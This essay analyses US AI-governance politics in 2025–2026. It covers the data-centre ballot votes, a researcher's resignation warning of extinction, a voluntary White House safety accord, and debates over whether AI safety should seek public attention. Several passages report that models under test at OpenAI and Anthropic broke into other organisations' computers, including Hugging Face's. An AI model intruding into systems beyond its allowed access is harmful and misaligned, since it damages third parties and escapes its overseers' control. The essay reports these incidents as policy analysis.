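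Blocking a law also takes less agreement than passing one. In *Seductive Salience*, Anton Leicht observes that the coalition against the federal ban, which ranged from Nashville musicians to people who fear human extinction, only had to oppose the ban. Its divisions appeared once Congress began to ask what should replace the ban. Suppose 60 senators oppose a ban, 20 to protect children, 20 to protect their states' powers and 20 because they fear dangerous models. All 60 will vote to remove it. A federal bill that sets strict rules to protect children and overrides state laws may satisfy the first 20, but it will lose the second 20 and perhaps the third.

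The Obernolte–Trahan draft faced two demands, and meeting one would not have met the other. Unions and consumer advocates objected to losing state laws, while the safety group wanted stronger measures against advanced AI.

The European delay is the exception, because companies needed new legislation and made rapid progress towards it. Only the Commission can propose EU laws, and it had come to agree with the companies. Legislators can also accept a delay more easily than a repeal, since they can say that they still support the law. The people who would have gained from rules on hiring software did not know who they were, much as in Wilson's account of policies that benefit many people a little. The American ban, by contrast, threatened governors and attorneys general, who knew what they would lose and had staff who could write letters opposing it.

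These state officials are the clearest reason the companies lost in Washington. They had expertise and access to senators, and they did not need a mass audience. Culpepper attributes these same advantages to business. Quiet politics favoured organised groups, and in this fight both sides had them.

AI developers were also divided, and Morgan and Ibsen found that business did better in public fights when it was united. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 while OpenAI sought exemptions, and the two companies or their leaders helped fund rival election networks. Legislators who wanted to regulate could therefore cite one leading developer against another, which opponents of the bank lobby could not do in 2000. But the resulting laws mostly required companies to publish safety frameworks like those several of them already had.

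Broad public support mattered most when legislators had to cast a recorded vote on a simple question, as in the Senate in July 2025, and much less when a governor or a committee settled the wording. Hare and Monogan's figures suggested that about a third of states might eventually adopt a testing law. By the end of 2025, two states, California and New York, had laws aimed at the most powerful models, and neither law required independent tests.

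## Data-centre votes and the AI warnings of autumn 2026

Organised groups shaped most AI rules between 2023 and 2026, but in the autumn of 2026 two issues drew in many other people. Residents of American towns voted on whether to allow data centres, and a researcher's resignation brought the idea that AI could cause human extinction to a huge audience. Both happened within about two months in the same country and involved the same companies. Opponents of data centres won enforceable local laws, while the warnings about extinction were followed by voluntary promises.

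### How data centres reached the ballot

The people who bear the burdens of a data centre know where it will stand. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) lists electricity costs, land use and local control among voters' concerns. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) adds pollution to these concerns and notes that Black environmental organisers had fought such projects for years. Supporters point to jobs, investment and property tax revenue.

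In many American towns, residents who collect enough signatures can propose a law or force a public vote on one the council has passed. On 7 April 2026, *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026*, a page on the election-tracking website Ballotpedia, listed at least five data-centre measures for the year. By 13 November, voters had decided 47 (McCauley, 2026, *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*). Some of that growth would have happened anyway, because many measures qualify for the ballot only in the summer.

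A petition in Wilmington, Ohio, suggests how large a local issue public can be. The city had rezoned four pieces of land for a $6 billion data centre. To force a vote, opponents needed 1,122 valid signatures, equal to 35% of turnout in the last election for governor. They filed 1,529, equal to nearly half of that turnout. Signing a petition takes little effort, and some of the signatures may have been invalid. Still, even on the most generous reading of the national polls, the issue public for AI is only about a third of adults.

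Other petitions never led to a vote. In Joplin, Missouri, opponents collected about 2,800 of the 5,000 signatures they needed. The clerk in Marana, Arizona, rejected a similar number of signatures because the petitions lacked legal descriptions of the land. A judge in Independence, Missouri, ruled that voters could not overturn a tax incentive for a data centre. In Mason, Michigan, residents who thought a new ordinance on data centres was too weak submitted 700 signatures against it. The council repealed the ordinance instead of holding a vote, and the mayor said that waiting would have left the city unable to act for five months.

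Campaigners also tried to ban large data centres throughout Ohio, for which they needed 413,487 signatures by 1 July. All 47 measures that voters had decided by mid-November were local, so the statewide ban was not among them. A few hundred motivated people can force a vote in a town, but a statewide campaign needs money and a large organisation.

### What voters decided on 3 November

The side that wanted to limit data centres won 40 of the 41 local contests on 3 November. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) gives Ballotpedia's count by type.

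| Voters' decision | Type of measure | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | Full ban on data centres | 5 |
| Approved | Partial ban, such as a ban on large data centres only | 12 |
| Approved | Six-month moratorium | 3 |
| Approved | New zoning rules | 2 |
| Approved | Voters must approve certain large projects | 2 |
| Approved | Financial guarantees from developers who want tax incentives | 1 |
| Approved | Non-binding statement of opposition | 2 |
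| Rejected | Non-binding statement of support | 7 |
| Rejected | Rezoning, land-use permission or terms for a project | 6 |
| Rejected | Stricter review of large projects (Harwood, North Dakota) | 1 |

Nine of the 40 wins were non-binding. Of the 31 with legal effect, 20 were in Ohio. Illinois had the second-highest number of contests, with seven, but all were advisory. The contests also overlapped, since Wilmington rejected four rezonings for one project.

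Some of the new laws are strict. Grove City, Ohio, now requires a public vote on any project that would take up more than 50 acres, draw more than 20 megawatts of power or need more than half a million gallons of water a day. Others, like the moratoriums in Maine, only delay a decision. A town's law applies only within its borders, so a developer can try the next town, and a state legislature can often override local rules.

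Harwood voted 325 to 105 against a measure that would have required an independent technical review, a public hearing and written findings before the city approved any large project. Some headlines said the town had voted in favour of data centres, including those of Greenwood (2026), *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers*, and Rogelberg (2026), *‘Like being hit between the eyes with a sledgehammer’*. That reading is doubtful, because the measure would not have affected the data centre that Applied Digital was already building there. Harwood's mayor, who opposed the measure, also objected to treating the result as a referendum on data centres. Residents who supported the measure blamed its defeat on a campaign against it, according to Minot Daily News' *Residents challenge narrative behind data center vote* (2026).

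Opponents of data centres could have won 40 of 41 contests even if a third of voters sided with the developers. In April, Port Washington, Wisconsin, voted 66% to 34% to require a public vote before the city created large special tax districts, which can help to pay for such projects. If opponents averaged 66% across the 41 contests, and towns varied with a standard deviation of 8 points, a majority for the developers would be two standard deviations from the average. That would happen in about 2% of towns, or about one in 41.

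Campaigners also chose where to collect signatures, and they were more likely to succeed where opposition was strong. National polls are therefore a better guide than these local votes to opinion across the country. In the Annenberg survey, 61% of adults opposed a new data centre in their area.

Ballotpedia's count does not divide voters by party, but opponents of data centres won in Kansas and Florida as well as in California and Illinois. A poll in Ohio also suggests that party made little difference. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that 71% of Ohioans told Bowling Green State University in October that they favoured a temporary ban on new data centres. Donald Trump won about 55% of Ohio's vote in 2024. If the poll's sample resembled that electorate, nearly half of his voters must have favoured the ban, even if everyone else did too.

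Candidates divided by party more clearly than voters did. Sherrod Brown, a Democrat, won a Senate seat in Ohio after calling his Republican opponent "the face of data centers". In Texas, the Democrat James Talarico was elected to the Senate after promising to end the state's sales tax exemption for data centres. The exemption's cost is approaching $3.3 billion, according to *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026). Gina Hinojosa, also a Democrat, won the Texas governorship after calling for a moratorium. Democrats did well across the country in November, so these victories do not show that the issue won votes. If Democrats keep campaigning on it and Republicans defend the industry, voters may divide by party as well.

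Very few voters named AI as the reason for their choice of candidate that month, yet large numbers voted against data centres. Much of the difference arises because voters have to weigh the issue against prices when they choose between candidates, but not when they vote on a single data centre.

### From a resignation to a deadline for auditors

Concern about catastrophic risk was growing before September. During the summer, OpenAI and Anthropic reported that models they were testing had broken into other organisations' computers, including those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. In July more than 1,300 employees of AI companies signed a letter asking for ways to slow the automation of AI development. In early September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and temporarily pause advanced AI development.

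Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He wrote that the companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". TechSpot's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warns the AI race could end in human extinction* (2026) dates the post to 8 September, although other reports give the 7th or the 9th. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him and put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at more than 10%. By 10 September Coxon's post had 159 million views and Hubinger's had 41 million, according to Newton's *The AI safety vibe shift* (2026).

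The main public steps in Washington over the next three months had little legal force.

| Date (2026) | Step | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| 10 September | Senator Josh Hawley's inquiry into the Hugging Face attack becomes public | Can gather evidence but cannot set rules |
| 14 September | President Trump calls fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" | None |
| 29 September | Trump and six companies sign an accord on AI safety | Voluntary |
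| 4 October | Trump announces an AI task force | Can coordinate federal agencies but cannot make law |
| 3 December | White House announces that the companies will hire outside auditors by 31 December | A date for a voluntary promise |

The Associated Press reported Trump's remark of 14 September in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). Fifteen days later he had lunch at the White House with the heads of the technology companies. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, describes the pact they signed. The companies agreed to work with independent auditors, who would assess whether AI systems worked as designed. They also promised to try to stop their systems from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that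 the pact also includes internal controls and oversight by company boards.

Trump compared the voluntary accord on super intelligence to a constitution, but it creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*), so nobody can take a company to court simply for breaking it. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The signatories left open the possibility of a later law (webindia123, 2026, *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence*).

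Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the task force, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026). A president can create such a body, and a later president can abolish it, without Congress.

According to the December announcement, reported by Reuters in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire auditors by the end of the year. The minimum standards for their internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the companies will choose their auditors before anyone has settled what the auditors should check. If Culpepper's theory of quiet politics is right, the standards will look much like what the companies already do.

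The promises could still have some indirect legal force. Federal law forbids companies from deceiving customers or investors, so a company that falsely claimed to have an outside auditor could face a lawsuit. Investors in Anthropic gained more reason to check its claims when its shares went on sale to the public on 19 November. But the law would punish only a false statement about an audit, so a company could comply fully even if its auditor reported serious dangers. California's SB 53, by contrast, lets the state fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation.

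### What the warnings caused

It is unclear how much credit Coxon deserves for the accord, which came three weeks after the post. Trump's "hoax" remark, six days after the post, suggests that the subject had reached the president, but researchers had resigned with similar warnings before. According to Fortune (2026), Jan Leike's post about resigning from OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's about resigning from Anthropic in February 2026 drew about 1 million in two days. Hubinger had also been warning publicly for years that AI might kill people.

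If the message was old, the difference must lie mostly in the circumstances, or in luck. Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, points to the Hugging Face attack and to recent mathematical breakthroughs, which had convinced more outsiders that AI was becoming powerful. On the same day as Coxon's post, OpenAI announced its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the best-known open questions in mathematics. The company had also published several warnings over the preceding weekend. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #81*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, write that the heads of AI companies added to the attention by calling for a slowdown. The centre campaigns on AI risk, so it has an interest in describing the surge as large.

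Support from people still working at Anthropic probably mattered too. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, notes that earlier departures had not brought such open agreement from senior staff. Readers could dismiss one unhappy former employee more easily than the person in charge of the company's alignment research. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares, and critics told Curi, Mills and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, that the companies were exaggerating the danger to raise their value and to invite rules that would favour them. This explanation fits Coxon's post badly, because he had left Anthropic and accused it of acting irresponsibly.

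The surge of attention was also narrower than it looked from the 159 million views on X. X counts a view each time a post appears on a screen, so the total includes views from outside the United States, repeat views and views by people who scrolled past. Hiscott and Hendrycks wrote that AI risk had soared in "public salience", but they meant attention. Salience in the sense of priority over other issues hardly changed. In open-ended survey questions about the country's main problem, the share of answers in the technology category stayed at about 1%.

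In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of Americans on 17–20 September, 73% worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% thought it would be good to slow AI development. Without answers to the same questions from August, we can't tell whether either figure rose or how far the post changed opinion.

The content of the accord suggests that its causes predate the post. The promise about unintended access to other systems addresses the kind of incident that OpenAI and Anthropic had reported that summer. The Obernolte–Trahan draft bill had already included outside audits in June. Trump had signed an executive order on AI and security the same month. EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026) describes the order as a plan for government to work with companies to strengthen their defences against attack. Trump also faced an election in five weeks, and data centres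 were already causing trouble for Republicans in the campaign.

Coxon's post probably affected the timing of the accord more than its terms. The best test would be when the White House and the companies began to negotiate. If they had a draft by August, the post can at most have hurried them. If they started after 8 September, the warnings deserve more of the credit, although the companies would still have drawn on others' existing proposals.

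The Sanders–Casar bill had not become law by early December, and the warnings did not deter investors. On 18 November the Center for AI Safety published a statement criticising Anthropic's risk-taking, which more than 1,000 people, including Nobel laureates, have since signed. The next day Anthropic raised more than $81 billion in the largest share offering on record, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

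### Whether opposition to buildings spread to safety rules

| | Data centres | Catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Who was mobilised | Residents, petitioners, environmental groups | Company researchers, safety groups, a few members of Congress |
| What they objected to | Bills, water use, noise and loss of land | A future loss of control, and recent hacking by AI models |
| Who made the decision | Voters in towns and counties | The president and six companies |
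| What they won | Bans, moratoriums and required public votes | Promises of controls and audits |
| What could undo it | A new local vote or a state law | The companies or the president, at any time |

Campaigners on catastrophic AI risk had no equivalent of the local votes on data centres. A town can refuse a data centre a building permit, but it has no practical way to test a model that a company trains in another state. The nearest equivalent would be a statewide ballot measure, like the ones that gave California its privacy law, but qualifying one takes hundreds of thousands of signatures. The warnings reached millions of people who had no petition to sign or measure to vote on, so power over model safety stayed with the few who could speak directly to the companies.

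The 41 contests don't show that voters wanted stricter rules for AI models, because the measures dealt with land, electricity, water and money. The Annenberg surveys also suggest that opposition to data centres is separate from attitudes to AI, since opposition to local data centres grew while views of AI's effect on the country hardly changed. A company can answer many of the local objections by paying for its own power supply or building somewhere else, and neither would make its models safer.

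The White House also kept the subjects apart. On the day he signed the accord, Trump repeated his support for building data centres quickly. When a reporter asked whether this would hurt Republicans in November, he said the companies would make communities "happy" and contribute heavily to them. He was offering safety promises to people who feared AI and money to people living near data centres, and neither offer limited what the companies could build.

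Some politicians connected the votes with the AI warnings. After the votes, Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, joked that technology executives would need to "plant new forests for all of the subpoenas" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*). Democrats will be able to issue subpoenas from January 2027, when they take control of both chambers of Congress. Investigators who begin with electricity bills could go on to request records of safety tests.

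Local officials may also have taken notice. On 8 December, voters in Hollis, Maine, were due to consider a moratorium on data centres. It originally covered those of at least 25,000 square feet, but on 4 November, the day after the other towns voted, the Hollis board lowered the threshold to 2,500. The timing may be a coincidence, and the change again concerned buildings.

State legislatures will provide better evidence in 2027, when members from towns that rejected data centres vote on AI safety bills. Researchers could compare their votes with those of same-party members from similar districts that had no data-centre measure. If the two groups vote alike on testing and audits, opposition to data centres has probably stayed a local land dispute.

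## Whether AI governance should seek or avoid public attention

In 2026, opponents of data centres took their case to voters and won binding local laws, while people who feared losing control of AI got promises from companies. Campaigners draw different lessons from this. Some want much more public attention for AI safety, some want to keep its technical rules out of elections, and others want to prepare laws now and wait for a scandal.

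### Three strategies

Trippenbach and colleagues argue for raising the salience of AI. When few voters rank an issue highly, they say, organised interests and officials decide it, and in the United States the technology lobby and the Trump administration will favour speed over caution. They point to campaigns on civil rights, climate and gun rights, which raised the salience of those issues and changed policy. They expect people to respond to AI too if campaigners talk about jobs and children instead of extinction, and they expect the resulting "policy demand" to let governments pass structural measures against AI's risks.

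Those who argue that campaigns work cite a count of nearly 300 American interest groups that have had a measurable effect on policy since 1945. The count leaves out groups that failed, so it shows that campaigns can work but not how likely they are to succeed.

Several groups already seek public attention. PauseAI organises street protests, and ControlAI pays online video makers. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that ControlAI's own YouTube videos drew just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026, while a single paid collaboration drew 1.6 million. Over the previous decade, donors who feared extinction had instead spent hundreds of millions of dollars trying to win over elite institutions.

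Growing awareness of AI risk has not yet made AI a public priority. Existential Risk Observatory's *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* reports that about a quarter of Americans included AI when asked to list three events that could cause human extinction within a century. The group considers its goal of raising awareness almost achieved, but very few people name AI when Gallup asks each month about the country's most important problem.

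Leicht, who writes about AI policy, argues that advocates and companies should settle precise safety rules while few voters are paying attention. He expects AI's benefits to spread thinly through the economy and its harms to be local and easy to see. The dangers that worry him most, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, may come without warning signs that voters can recognize. He also expects that once AI is salient, people will blame it for unemployment and cultural grievances whether or not it caused them, and politicians will fit it into their existing campaigns. Rules for powerful models need to be precise because a crude rule can do harm, for example by leading developers to use their strongest systems only inside the company.

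He thinks some AI issues need public attention. Congress won't redistribute money to workers who lose their jobs unless voters demand it, and public anger is effective at stopping bad laws. On these issues he advises preparing ideas early. An advocate could, for example, explain to politicians likely to campaign on lost jobs why a higher corporate income tax would work better than a tax on tokens, the units of text that AI systems process.

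Culpepper sees latent public support for regulating AI. He told Grossmann that majorities on the left and right want it, but that politicians hold back because they fear losing to China and because the economy depends on AI investment. He expects a scandal to give an opening to reformers who have a measure ready, as happened in banking and privacy, and thinks a financial crash or a safety failure is at least as likely as job losses to cause one. A crash could come because AI companies invest heavily in one another and in data centres that may never pay for themselves. He doesn't expect the public's advantage after a scandal to last, telling Gultasli in *Populism Is Democracy's Way of the People Telling Elites to 'Listen Harder'* that scandals are "temporary punctuations within a broader equilibrium of business dominance".

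### Attention and party division

Leicht fears that public attention will make AI policy partisan. Some of the best evidence on how party conflict over AI begins comes from before ChatGPT, when few voters were following the subject. Jacobson and colleagues surveyed state legislators in the winter of 2021–22 and found that 76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans considered AI's social and ethical risks a major concern. However, 67% of Democrats favored formal government regulation, compared with 38% of Republicans.

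| State measure | Main requirement | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho, 2019: software that rates defendants before trial | Open the software to public inspection | Unanimous |
| Illinois, 2019: AI analysis of job interviews | Tell applicants and get their consent | Broad support from both parties |
| Illinois, 2021: amendment to that law | Report applicants' race and ethnicity | Some Republicans opposed |
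| Colorado, 2021: insurance pricing | Insurers test for discrimination and report | Party line |
| Colorado, 2022: facial recognition | Pause new purchases by police and schools | Some Republicans in favour |

Even without mass public attention, the parties divided over some of these measures when a bill raised the issue of racial discrimination or gave businesses new duties. Idaho's bill originally required proof that the software was free of bias, and it barely got out of committee. After its sponsor dropped that requirement and argued for transparency alone, every legislator voted for it. The sponsor's main ally was the bail insurance industry's trade association, whose members stood to lose business if judges relied on the software.

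Jacobson and colleagues suspect that some of this agreement was a "pseudo-consensus". Republicans may have accepted mild rules to head off stricter ones, while Democrats saw them as a first step. The study covers only measures that passed, so it cannot show how many bills failed because of party conflict. Still, it suggests that keeping AI out of public attention would not be enough to keep AI policy bipartisan.

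Congress has divided over AI since 2024, when a House task force of twelve Republicans and twelve Democrats agreed on 85 recommendations. For *I tried to document how every member of Congress feels about AI*, a NOTUS reporter sorted 256 members by their statements and bills in 2026. Nearly 70% of the Republicans were generally positive about AI and nearly 60% of the Democrats were generally critical, while fewer than 15% of each party took the other side. The sorting was subjective, and about a dozen Democrats moved out of the critical group after the reporter asked members to check their labels. Attention to AI and Trump's alliance with the technology companies both grew over those years, so either could have caused the split.

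Voters are less divided on AI than their representatives. *Both parties agree on AI, just not why*, a review of polls by the consultancy Penta, reports a party gap of 12 points on requiring safety reviews before companies release new models, and 13 points on trust in government to regulate AI. Voters may become more divided, as they did on climate change. Culpepper told Grossmann that Republican and Democratic voters held much the same views on climate change in the early 1990s, but party leaders then took opposite sides, and by 2015 it was among the most polarised subjects in the country.

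News outlets could speed up partisan division over AI risks. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, used a language model to classify the risks in 7,893 American articles from 2022 to 2024. Malicious use appeared in 43% of the articles from right-wing outlets, some of which accused the government of making AI "woke". Economic and environmental harm appeared in 26% of right-wing articles and 37% of left-wing ones. On safety failures, right-wing outlets wrote about extinction and loss of control, while left-wing outlets described systems that were unreliable or easy to trick. The language about safety failures was not partisan, but if an accident happened, readers of the two groups of outlets could still have very different ideas of what AI is. Only about 460 of the articles came from right-wing outlets, and the sample left out most paywalled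 articles, so these percentages are rough.

### Prices and precision

The data-centre campaigns support Leicht's claim that salient AI politics follows prices. Semafor's *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* describes Democratic candidates who demanded that companies pay more for their own energy, which fitted the party's wider message about the cost of living. But the economy also affects AI policy when salience is low. In Niskanen Center's *Making AI policy*, the political scientist Chinnu Parinandi says that states' adoption of AI policy has followed the economic cycle. Jacobson and colleagues, summarising related work, note that unemployment and inflation explained adoption better than whether one party controlled the state.

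Public attention gives politicians a reason to act fast. According to NOTUS's *Lawmakers Are Riding the AI Wave to Stardom*, members of Congress have introduced hundreds of AI bills, and observers think some are using the subject to make a name for themselves. Leicht cites Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, whose effort to take up AI safety produced a proposal he considers incoherent.

California's 2020 privacy measure is a strong counterexample, because its author worked out the details before the campaign began and voters only had to approve them. How precise a measure is therefore depends heavily on who writes it and when. Leicht could accept this, since he also wants advocates to prepare ideas early, but it weakens his case for keeping voters away from technical rules.

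### What quiet bargaining has delivered

California's SB 53 and the final version of New York's RAISE Act are the best recent examples of the quiet bargaining Leicht recommends, but their rules are close to what the leading companies were already doing.

Congress had passed no comparable law by early December 2026. Before that year's elections, LawAI, a research institute that studies law and AI, argued in *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws* that a bargain broadly acceptable to industry and its critics "may not be feasible". From January, any federal law will normally have to pass a Democratic Congress and be signed by Trump.

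Companies have also become less willing to bargain. The AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* notes that they called themselves "pro-regulation" in 2023 and later abandoned that position. Leicht hopes that both sides will use their election money to keep technical issues out of campaigns. Instead, they built rival networks to fight each other, as Urwin (2026) describes in *These Super PACs Are Plotting an AI Regulation Showdown in 2026*, although many of the advertisements did not mention AI.

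Leicht anticipates the objection that industry will never agree to real rules unless someone raises salience. He accepts that campaigners facing such an industry act rationally, and he warns companies that refusing a moderate rule now may bring a much harsher one later. The argument depends on how likely companies think the harsher rule is. Suppose accepting a moderate rule would cost a developer $100 million and prevent a law passed in anger that would cost it $600 million. On expected cost, the developer should accept if it thinks the angry law would otherwise have more than about a 17% chance (100/600) of passing.

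But the developer could also spend money on elections to make the angry law less likely. If $30 million cut the chance of that law from 20% to 10%, refusing the moderate rule would cost an expected $90 million, including the spending, which is less than accepting it. Leicht's strategy therefore relies on other people to keep the threat of public anger credible, and it fails if companies can cheaply reduce that threat. The biologists who wrote the rules for recombinant DNA faced a similar threat.

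### From jobs and children to loss of control

In the experiment by Trippenbach and colleagues, messages about jobs and children did best, and messages about extinction did worst. Internet searches show a similar pattern. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low through all the prominent warnings after ChatGPT's release. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when news spread about teenagers who had killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots. The deaths seem to have prompted these searches, though the data do not show what kind of regulation people wanted.

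The laws that follow public attention may have little to do with loss of control. The Take It Down Act, which passed the House by 409 votes to 2, bans the publication of intimate images without consent, including those made with AI. A developer can comply with it fully and still lose control of a powerful model. Worry about jobs leads most naturally to policies on retraining, benefits and taxes. Companies can also satisfy one group and leave out another. If Senator Cruz's 2025 compromise on state AI laws had held, children and artists would have kept some of their protections while safety bills such as RAISE remained at risk.

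Some rules address both children's safety and wider AI risks. A law that lets investigators demand a company's internal test records after a serious incident could apply both when a chatbot harms a child and when a model breaks into another company's computers, if it defines "incident" broadly enough. Campaigners who use children's safety to win support for wider rules therefore need to get a definition that covers both into the bill, because parents have no particular reason to notice if a committee narrows it.

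### Waiting for a scandal

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face was an early test of Culpepper's prediction. Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) reports that Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and that OpenAI admitted responsibility on 21 July. The same day, Senator Mark Warner introduced a bill for testing advanced models before release, which his staff had almost certainly drafted earlier. Although the case combined a failure, a named company and a prepared bill, Washington's main response by early December was a voluntary accord.

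Culpepper could reply that the intrusion was not a scandal in his sense, because he requires wrongdoing to become salient as well as public. This defence is fair, but it makes the prediction very hard to refute, since only events that arouse the public would count.

### The democratic objection

Keeping an issue quiet lets people who already have influence decide when everyone else gets a say. In *AI Is Going to Emerge as a Key Issue Concerning Voters*, Schneier (2026) argues that AI is now a political issue on which voters must decide and demand accountability. The people with influence are also unrepresentative. In *AI titans influencing regulation*, Chalfant (2026) describes technology executives as fixtures in Congress. AI experts are also far more optimistic about the technology than the public is.

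Leicht says this objection keeps him awake. He replies that elected representatives in a republic may spend their term looking for a solution, and that voters can then judge them on their record. He would give them until at least the next presidential election, in 2028.

The reply works best for decisions that voters can trace and later reverse. Few voters could find out how a legislator had voted on one definition inside a long bill, so they may have no usable record to judge. If a company publishes a dangerous model that anyone can copy, a new Congress cannot recall it. Leicht's method for keeping the subject quiet also relies on unelected advocates and companies with money to spend.

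Noisy politics can also be undemocratic, because the people who mobilise on an issue may not represent the majority. One compromise would allow private negotiation but require legislators to publish the text well before a separate, recorded vote. They could also set the law to expire after the next election, so that voters get a second chance to influence it without following the subject constantly. But companies would get a second chance too, and those that oppose the rules would only need to prevent their renewal.

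### Institutions that need less attention

A regulator can keep working after voters lose interest if a statute gives it specific duties, deadlines, money and staff who understand the technology. The American nuclear regulator has lasted half a century this way. Hostile leadership can undo much of that. Mukunda (2026) explains in *AI has no future without credible regulation* that the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 on 29 June 2026 that a president may dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will, ending almost a century of protection. Firm statutory deadlines help, because people with a stake in a rule can ask a court to enforce them. The president also cannot dismiss the heads of state regulators, such as New York's new office for AI developers.

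Incident reporting informs officials even when journalists aren't interested. LawAI (2026) considers voluntary reports inadequate and wants mandatory ones, with powers to investigate and more visibility into how companies use models internally. The definition of an incident is again the weak point, because California's SB 53 counts a loss of control as reportable only if it kills or injures someone, so the Hugging Face intrusion might not have qualified. Companies may also fail to notice incidents, or hide them, unless inspectors can examine their records and fine them for failing to report.

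Legal triggers put a rule into effect automatically when something measurable happens, such as a developer using more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model or a model failing a safety test, so legislators need to vote only once. A computing threshold can go out of date. If better methods halve the computing needed for a given ability every year, matching a model that took 10²⁶ operations in 2025 would take about 1.25 × 10²⁵ in 2028, and the new model would fall below the threshold. A safety test is less likely to go out of date, but somebody independent has to run it. Legislators can also postpone the trigger, as the EU did with its rules for high-risk systems.

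Having a bill already drafted lets legislators act during a short period of public attention. An opinion article on ArcaMax calls for legislation "on the shelf" before an AI catastrophe, and argues that the 15 days California allows for reporting one may be too long. Someone has to keep the draft current and find sponsors in both parties, possibly through years of failed attempts to pass it. Even then, the bill may not address the next crisis. Industry may also weaken the law once attention fades, unless the text rules out weakening amendments, as California's privacy measure did.

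Lobbying disclosure helps the attentive public see who is behind an argument, but American federal law mainly covers paid contact with officials and misses much of the persuasion aimed at voters. According to *The Influence Machine*, in the newsletter itbb, a marketing agency offered lifestyle influencers $5,000 per video in April 2026 to talk about China and AI. A non-profit called Build American AI supplied the brief, and viewers were not told who had paid. Disclosure rules would have to cover such payments by all sides, including safety groups, and would still achieve little without reporters who read the filings.

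Citizens' assemblies bring together randomly chosen residents, who hear evidence, discuss it and make recommendations. They need balanced evidence and a government that has promised to respond. Ireland's assembly of 99 citizens recommended legalising abortion, and voters agreed in a 2018 referendum. In France, President Macron promised to put forward the proposals of a 150-member climate convention "without filter", but his government dropped or weakened many of them.

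An assembly could settle some AI questions more easily than others. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) analysed arguments about AI by guests on a popular podcast. Disputes over extinction and jobs came mostly from different forecasts and beliefs about causes, while disputes over AI companions turned more on values and definitions. Experts have no special authority over values, so an assembly has a strong claim to decide what kinds of AI companion children may use. An assembly cannot supply missing evidence about how fast AI will advance, and experts who debated that question for months barely moved closer to agreement.

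Assemblies are too small and slow to handle every technical rule, so researchers are testing ways to consult many more people. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, gave each participant an AI agent that interviewed them and then spoke for them in a discussion with other agents. Another agent drafted the group's policy. When the agents wrote open-ended policy statements, they agreed almost at once, so the researchers had them divide a budget among four priorities instead. They measured how close the result came to what a person wanted as

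100 − ½ Σ*ᵢ* |*pᵢ* − *gᵢ*|,

where *pᵢ* is the percentage the person would give priority *i* and *gᵢ* is the group's percentage. If someone wanted 40, 30, 20 and 10 and the group chose 25 for each, the score would be 80.

In an experiment with 746 people, participants preferred the agents to a single AI system that simply asked for their views. Most preferred taking part in the discussion themselves, but the agents closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single system and direct participation, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness.

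The main danger is that some agents would have more influence than others. In nearly 6,000 simulated discussions, agents gained influence when their instructions told them to write longer messages, cooperate less or state preferences as numbers, and when they were built on certain companies' models. People who knew how to instruct an agent would therefore have more influence than people who did not. Several of the researchers work at Google DeepMind, whose products such rules would govern. A government using this method would need someone independent of the developers to choose the models, and to write and publish a single set of instructions for all agents.
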